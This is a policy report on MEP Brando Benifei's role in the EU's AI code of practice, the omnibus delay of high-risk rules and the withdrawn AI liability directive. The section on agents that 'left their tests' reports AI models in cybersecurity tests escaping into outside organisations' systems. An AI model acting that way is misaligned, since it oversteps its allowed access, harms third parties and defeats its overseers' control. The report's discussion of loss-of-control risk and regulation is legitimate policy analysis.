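The European Commission received the finished code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Parliament's research service counted 40 measures in the code, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security (EPRS, 2025).

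Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, considering discrimination, privacy and democratic processes as they do.

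On discrimination, the code is better from Benifei's point of view than the third draft, but weaker than the second. A company must now consider discrimination, but need not analyse it further if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The code generally requires outside evaluators, as the working group had asked, but exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

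Benifei accepted the result. In a joint statement on 16 July, he and McNamara called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that they also described it as a first layer of protection and worried about how it would work in practice. They urged every maker to sign and said that the code's value would depend on whether the AI Office was willing to act. His March letter had asked Virkkunen to reject a code that did not properly protect fundamental rights and democracy. With three weeks left before the duties began, he evidently decided that an imperfect code was better than none.

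### Lobbying and American pressure

The March letter referred to "the current geopolitical situation" but did not mention lobbying or the United States directly. The next day, Benifei told Fortune that he thought there was pressure from the United States, but that it was "very naive" to expect a weaker code to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". The month before, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to be stricter with American technology companies.

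Benifei offered no evidence that the drafters had changed the list of risks because of American pressure, and European industry was also pressing for a lighter code. Twelve European digital-sector associations wrote to the Commission about the third draft, which Benifei considered too weak. They called it encouraging but "still insufficient" and said its reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, Benifei and McNamara said in their July statement that lobbying and geopolitics had put the drafting under considerable pressure, but that the code still balanced the concerns of industry and civil society.

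The industry group CCIA Europe, whose members include large American technology companies, objected that the code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and so would burden companies that signed more than those that did not. Its policy manager Boniface de Champris acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler but said that the copyright provisions had got worse, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

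Each demand added to a voluntary code gives companies another reason not to sign. Most of the leading Western developers signed that summer, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. Meta refused, arguing like CCIA that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse to sign must still assess systemic risks under Article 55.

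Benifei has generally been more measured about large technology companies than his reference to "Big Tech" might suggest. He told Alfieri, in *European rules an added value also for companies*, that these companies disliked the AI Act's rules on copyright and on labelling AI-generated content, but that everyone had to work together on applying them. He also rejected the complaint that the Act was keeping new products out of Europe, saying the blocked products were caught in a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The AI Act was not the main obstacle for either Apple or Meta. His explanation fits Apple, which cited the Digital Markets Act in June 2024 when it delayed its AI features in the EU, but not Meta, whose decision a month later to withhold a model that could process images mainly concerned data protection.

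In an article for The European Files' *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe’s potential* (2025), he argued more sharply that people who praise unregulated markets look at two or three very successful companies and ignore the accidents and violations of users' rights. He said American lawsuits against makers of generative AI could bring their business model "to its knees". Those lawsuits are also an argument for relying on the courts, because they show that existing law can threaten AI companies without an AI Act. Benifei favours regulating earlier because he thinks people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, as they trust appliances that carry the EU's safety mark.

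Benifei's answer to the objection that EU rules target American firms is that the Act covers everyone who wants to sell AI in Europe. He made this point in a podcast interview reported by Mukherjee, in reply to the opposite worry that the Act would put European companies at a disadvantage. He is legally right, since the 10^25 threshold applies regardless of a company's nationality. But American companies make many of the largest models, so Article 55 affects them most.

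### The India summit and international rules

In November 2023, Britain convened the summit that Benifei and his colleagues had asked von der Leyen and Biden to hold earlier that year. More followed, and on 20 February 2026 he spoke on a panel about the code at the fourth, the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He presented the code as a possible model for how other countries could deal with the most advanced AI.

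According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026), Benifei said the code was meant to "build a culture of restraint" and to prevent both existential risks and risks to democracy, such as the spread of misinformation. He explained that lawmakers had put the details in a code instead of the Act so that the rules could keep up with the technology. He called the drafting a "co-legislative process" involving developers, academics and civil society. But his March 2025 letter had insisted that the code could not do the legislature's work. The two positions are compatible only if the code fills in the details of duties that the Act has already set.

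Benifei acknowledged that many companies already followed much of the code, but he wanted Parliament to make sure that the AI Office had the means to enforce it and could match "very powerful" private companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) supported his concern. It reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff days before the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026.

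When the moderator asked for one recommendation to the leaders at the summit, Benifei said that military AI and loss of control needed more international cooperation. He did not expect business to provide it, "not because they are bad" but because it was not their role. He said governments had to lead and should not "lose any more time".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another panellist, gave a better reason why companies could not solve the problem alone. Their leaders say they would like to take more safety measures but that competition and geopolitics prevent them. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, whereas an agreement among governments could slow them all at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted Chinese developers to take part as equals. Paula Goldman, also on the panel, was more concerned with helping organisations trust AI in particular settings, since medicine needs different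 controls from customer service. Benifei replied that safety and wider use of AI "must go in parallel".

The code would be of limited help with the two dangers Benifei named, loss of control and military AI. It requires signatories to assess loss of control, so other governments could borrow those measures. But the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the EU has no comparable text to offer on military AI. Benifei did not propose a treaty or say what limits he wanted on weapons.

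The Commission has since moved somewhat in the direction he wanted. In October 2026, Uuk wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing Politico, that Virkkunen would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU was also backing a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. President Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, such a body could monitor the companies' public conduct but might struggle to get inside information.

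### Deepfakes and democracy

By June 2026 Benifei described generative AI as both a danger to democracy and a possible help to it. Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"* (2026) reports that he warned about people abusing deepfakes to create disinformation and called for an EU app through which citizens could take part in politics. Schröter had reported the day before, in *Il digitale e l'intelligenza artificiale come mezzi per avvicinare le istituzioni* (2026), that Benifei said it was time to work out how AI could help citizens understand political decisions and help institutions understand citizens.

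The warning repeats a concern from his March 2025 letter, but the code can address only part of it. A signatory has to assess whether its model could manipulate people on a large scale. A single faked video of a candidate, made with a small model two days before a local election, would probably fall outside Article 55. The Act's separate duty to label deepfakes would apply, but people trying to deceive voters have little reason to obey it.

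## Postponed rules and liability for harm

While Benifei was arguing over the code of practice in 2025, governments and companies were asking the Commission to postpone the Act itself. In 2026 they won a delay for high-risk systems. By then the Commission had also withdrawn a proposal that would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. Benifei openly fought the withdrawal, but his view of the delay is much harder to establish.

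### The campaign to stop the clock

On 6 June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to pause or postpone parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. A month later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Euronews (2025) reported that they wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, whose makers were weeks away from having to comply.

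The duties for general-purpose models began on time that August, but calls to pause the Act continued. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on the EU's competitiveness, called the Act a "source of uncertainty" (Nugent, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, 2025). On 22 September the Commission official Yvo Volman told the Civil Liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). Two months later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. This was consistent with Volman's statement, which ruled out only a general pause, but companies that had relied on the original dates had reason to feel misled.

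The case for postponing the rules was mostly practical. The Act requires the provider of a CV-screening tool to examine its training data for bias, but doesn't specify which tests to run or how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable. European standards bodies were supposed to settle such questions, and a provider that followed their standards could presume that it complied with the law, but the standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), also cites governments' delays in designating enforcement authorities. Benifei complained about these delays himself in April 2026, which supports this part of the argument, although he did so to press governments to hurry up.

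Axel Voss, a German EPP member and long-standing ally of Benifei's on AI liability, argued that endless talk of rewriting the AI Act creates uncertainty and damages Brussels' reputation as a serious regulator, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect Europe Weighs Pausing the AI Act*. According to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, the Center for Democracy and Technology described a "vicious circle" in which the prospect of a pause can itself lead governments to delay. Some governments at its round table wanted a pause because the standards were late, but said it should be limited and targeted.

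Both sides had a point. A small software company can't easily comply with a duty that nobody has explained in technical terms. But the lack of standards justifies a delay only until they are ready, and two years was a guess at how long that would take.

### What the omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to deal with this by tying the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never confirmed this, they would begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

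Under this plan, companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission acted. Parliament preferred to fix the two last dates in the law. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members leading work on the proposal, said she wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the full Parliament adopted this position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

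The Commission had put the delay in the same bill as several more contentious changes, which risked holding it up. If the negotiators had not finished by 2 August 2026, the original duties would have taken effect, perhaps for only a few months. Laura Caroli, a critic of the proposal, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the Commission should have secured the postponement first. She had advised Benifei during the AI Act negotiations, but she was writing for herself. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) also asked for the postponement to be handled separately. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, was one of the proposal's main supporters and had lobbied for simplification since early 2025.

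The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), less than five weeks before the original rules would have applied.

For most high-risk systems on the Act's list, the duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, according to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus*. Suppose a company uses a CV-screening tool to reject an applicant in January 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool's provider would already have had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the employer would have had to tell the applicant about the tool. Now neither AI Act duty applies until December 2027. Equality and data protection law still apply, but they don't require the provider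 to prove, before selling the tool, that it meets the Act's standards.

The delay may also have a lasting effect. The Act's high-risk duties generally don't cover a system that is already on the market when they start, unless the provider later changes its design significantly. A provider that launches a CV-screening tool in 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting those duties. Software changes often, so many providers will lose this exemption, but the 16 extra months let more of them use it.

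The rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools* gives both new dates. Parliament's March position would have eased the Act's duties for several kinds of product that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The final law singles out machinery, so a maker of industrial robots will deal with AI safety under the EU's machinery rules instead of having to satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements.

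The omnibus also banned "nudification" tools, which Parliament insisted on outlawing after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Malta Daily's *European Parliament Approves AI Act Changes, Including Ban on ‘Nudifier’ Apps* explains that the ban covers AI that creates sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, as well as AI that generates child sexual abuse material. McNamara, the other lead negotiator, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate. It made the package easier to support for members who disliked the delay, so a vote for the omnibus is weak evidence that a member wanted the delay.

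### Benifei's own view of the delay

There is little on record from Benifei about the omnibus. On 28 June 2026, 12 days after Parliament's vote, the Italian newspaper La Repubblica published *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* ("If Europe is chasing the US and China, it is not the AI Act's fault"). A news index lists the article under Benifei's name, but this doesn't establish that he wrote it.

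The headline matches Benifei's earlier views. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, he complained that he had heard for many years that the Act was an obstacle to innovation, and was still hearing it after the law took effect. But someone can reject that criticism and still accept a delay because the standards are late, so his defence of the Act does not show what he thought of the new dates.

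Parliament approved the final text of the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that 114 S&D members voted in favour, four voted against, 11 abstained and seven did not vote. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that the French Socialists largely abstained. A member of the group was therefore more likely than not to have supported the omnibus, but these totals can't show how Benifei voted or why.

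### What the withdrawn directive would have done

Benifei's position on liability is better documented. The Commission proposed the AI liability directive in September 2022 because people harmed by AI often can't tell how the harm happened. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, said existing liability rules are difficult for victims and companies because modern AI is complex, opaque and unpredictable.

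Suppose the rejected applicant suspects that the CV-screening tool marked her down for taking time off to raise children, and she wants compensation from its provider. In most European legal systems she would have to prove that the provider was at fault, that she suffered a loss and that the fault caused it. But the evidence is in the provider's training data and test results, which she has never seen.

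The directive would not have given her a new right to compensation. She would still have sued under national law, but with help at two points:

1. If she had made a plausible case and the provider refused to hand over its records, a court could have ordered it to disclose them. Had the provider disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.
2. If the records showed a relevant breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to examine the data for bias, the court could have presumed that this breach led to her low score, provided that this was reasonably likely.

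She would still have had to prove that the low score cost her the job. The provider could also have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that an unbiased version of the tool would have ranked her just as low. The directive therefore would not have made AI companies pay for every bad outcome, though critics sometimes spoke as if it would.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers software, including AI. National rules based on it apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The table compares the directive with the proposal that the Commission withdrew.

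| | Withdrawn AI liability directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Claimant must prove it, unless the court presumes it | Claimant need not prove it, but must show that the product was defective |
| Help with evidence | Disclosure orders for high-risk AI; presumption linking fault to the AI's output | Disclosure orders; presumptions of defect or causation in some difficult cases |
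| Harm | Whatever national fault-based law covers | Death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |

The revised directive would help someone injured by a faulty surgical robot. It would not help the applicant, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as a lost job opportunity. She may have a discrimination claim against the employer, and EU equality law already makes such claims easier to prove. But that does not give her a claim against the company that built the tool.

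### The withdrawal and Benifei's response

The Commission listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that a Commission official, Ioana Mazilescu, told the Internal Market committee a week later that the main reason was that the file was difficult. The directive's supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry. Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability. Benifei, who followed the proposal for the S&D in the Legal Affairs committee, said he was disappointed.

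Both explanations may be partly true. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* links the decision to American political pressure but also says the directive had always been "on shaky ground" in Europe. According to the law firm Wiggin, people had begun to ask whether the EU still needed the directive once it had the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

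In April 2025 Benifei and Voss wrote a joint letter criticising the withdrawal. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) summarised their argument that without common rules, national laws could diverge and people harmed by AI could have weaker protection, which would undermine the wider aims of EU policy on AI. Voss's group often opposed Benifei, but he had also found an ally there for his letter on the code of practice the month before. Lagodinsky (2025) made a similar case for the Greens that April in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, arguing that the withdrawal would harm competitiveness as well as consumers.

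The fear of fragmentation is reasonable, since a company selling the same tool in several countries may face different rules on proof in each. But the directive would have reduced the differences only somewhat, because it left the definition of fault and the kinds of loss to national law and let governments keep rules more generous to claimants. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Legal Affairs committee, recommended the more ambitious solution of making a single operator strictly liable for harm from each high-risk system, so that victims would not have to prove fault.

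Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* reports another argument from Voss's adviser. Large technology companies can push liability onto the smaller firms that build on their models, for example through contracts. Under joint and several liability, a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible for the harm, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. This would protect a small European software firm if the fault lay in an American company's model, provided the firm could afford to pursue its supplier.

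### The agents that left their tests

In 2026 the argument about liability shifted from job applicants to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had got into the systems of outside organisations. Members of Parliament who wanted liability rules could now cite real victims who had never bought or used the models.

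The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, soon after some of these incidents. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the maker to reduce its risks, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that the first formal requests for information covered how companies protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May.

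In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

Benifei told Soares that the AI Office already had strong powers and could "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". He wanted the Commission to give it the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately. He called for clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", with enforcement and fines large enough to deter companies, but he did not want to ban research.

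His words "placed on the EU market" point to the main legal difficulty. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a simulated network fits neither category neatly, because its maker intended a laboratory test but the agent reached real computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over unreleased models, since the Act is built around the sale of products. The Commission replied that makers must manage systemic risks over a model's whole life, starting with its "large pre-training run".

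The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a duty to assess loss of control would be of little use if it began only after the most dangerous tests were over. But a recall would do little about a model that is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down one model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its maker had fixed the safety problems.

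### The October 2026 dispute over compensation

If the AI Office fined a company for one of these incidents, the organisation whose systems the agent had entered would not receive the money. Benifei can therefore hold, without contradicting himself, that the AI Office has enough power and that the law still has a gap. In October Jahangir interviewed him about what the directive's withdrawal had left uncovered, how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use AI, and the case for a new European approach. Uuk, speaking in the same programme, said Benifei, Voss and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak were among the members who thought the incidents had revealed gaps in the law. In Uuk's summary, they were concerned that people and businesses are not fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments.

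The full Parliament debated the issue on 22 October. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a split in the majority that normally supports the Commission. For the S&D, Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reinstated. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered development and testing. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying that nobody calls the charger innovative and that the manufacturer has to pay. OpenAI's Sam Altman had floated his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks independently.

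Kokalari answered for the centre-right that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which had not yet taken effect. She said the Socialists and Greens seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". Her argument for waiting is reasonable for safety duties, since nobody can yet know how well they will work. It is weaker on compensation, because the AI Act will give victims no right to damages even when all of it applies. Kokalari had led the work on the omnibus, which is one reason so much of the Act was not yet in force.

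Existing national law gives her side a better answer. A company can already sue someone who negligently damages its computer systems, and the developers had publicly described what their agents did, so causation should be easier to prove than in the job applicant's case. The old directive mainly helped claimants who lacked evidence, so it would have added little here. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help a hacked company, because only individuals can claim under it. Even an individual might fail, since a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market. Gori noted that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will, and that a court would then have to decide whether that is enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

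Van Sparrentak's proposal therefore fits the 2026 incidents better than simply reviving the directive, as Agius Saliba asked. The directive would have been more useful to the applicant, who has trouble getting evidence from a company that has disclosed nothing.
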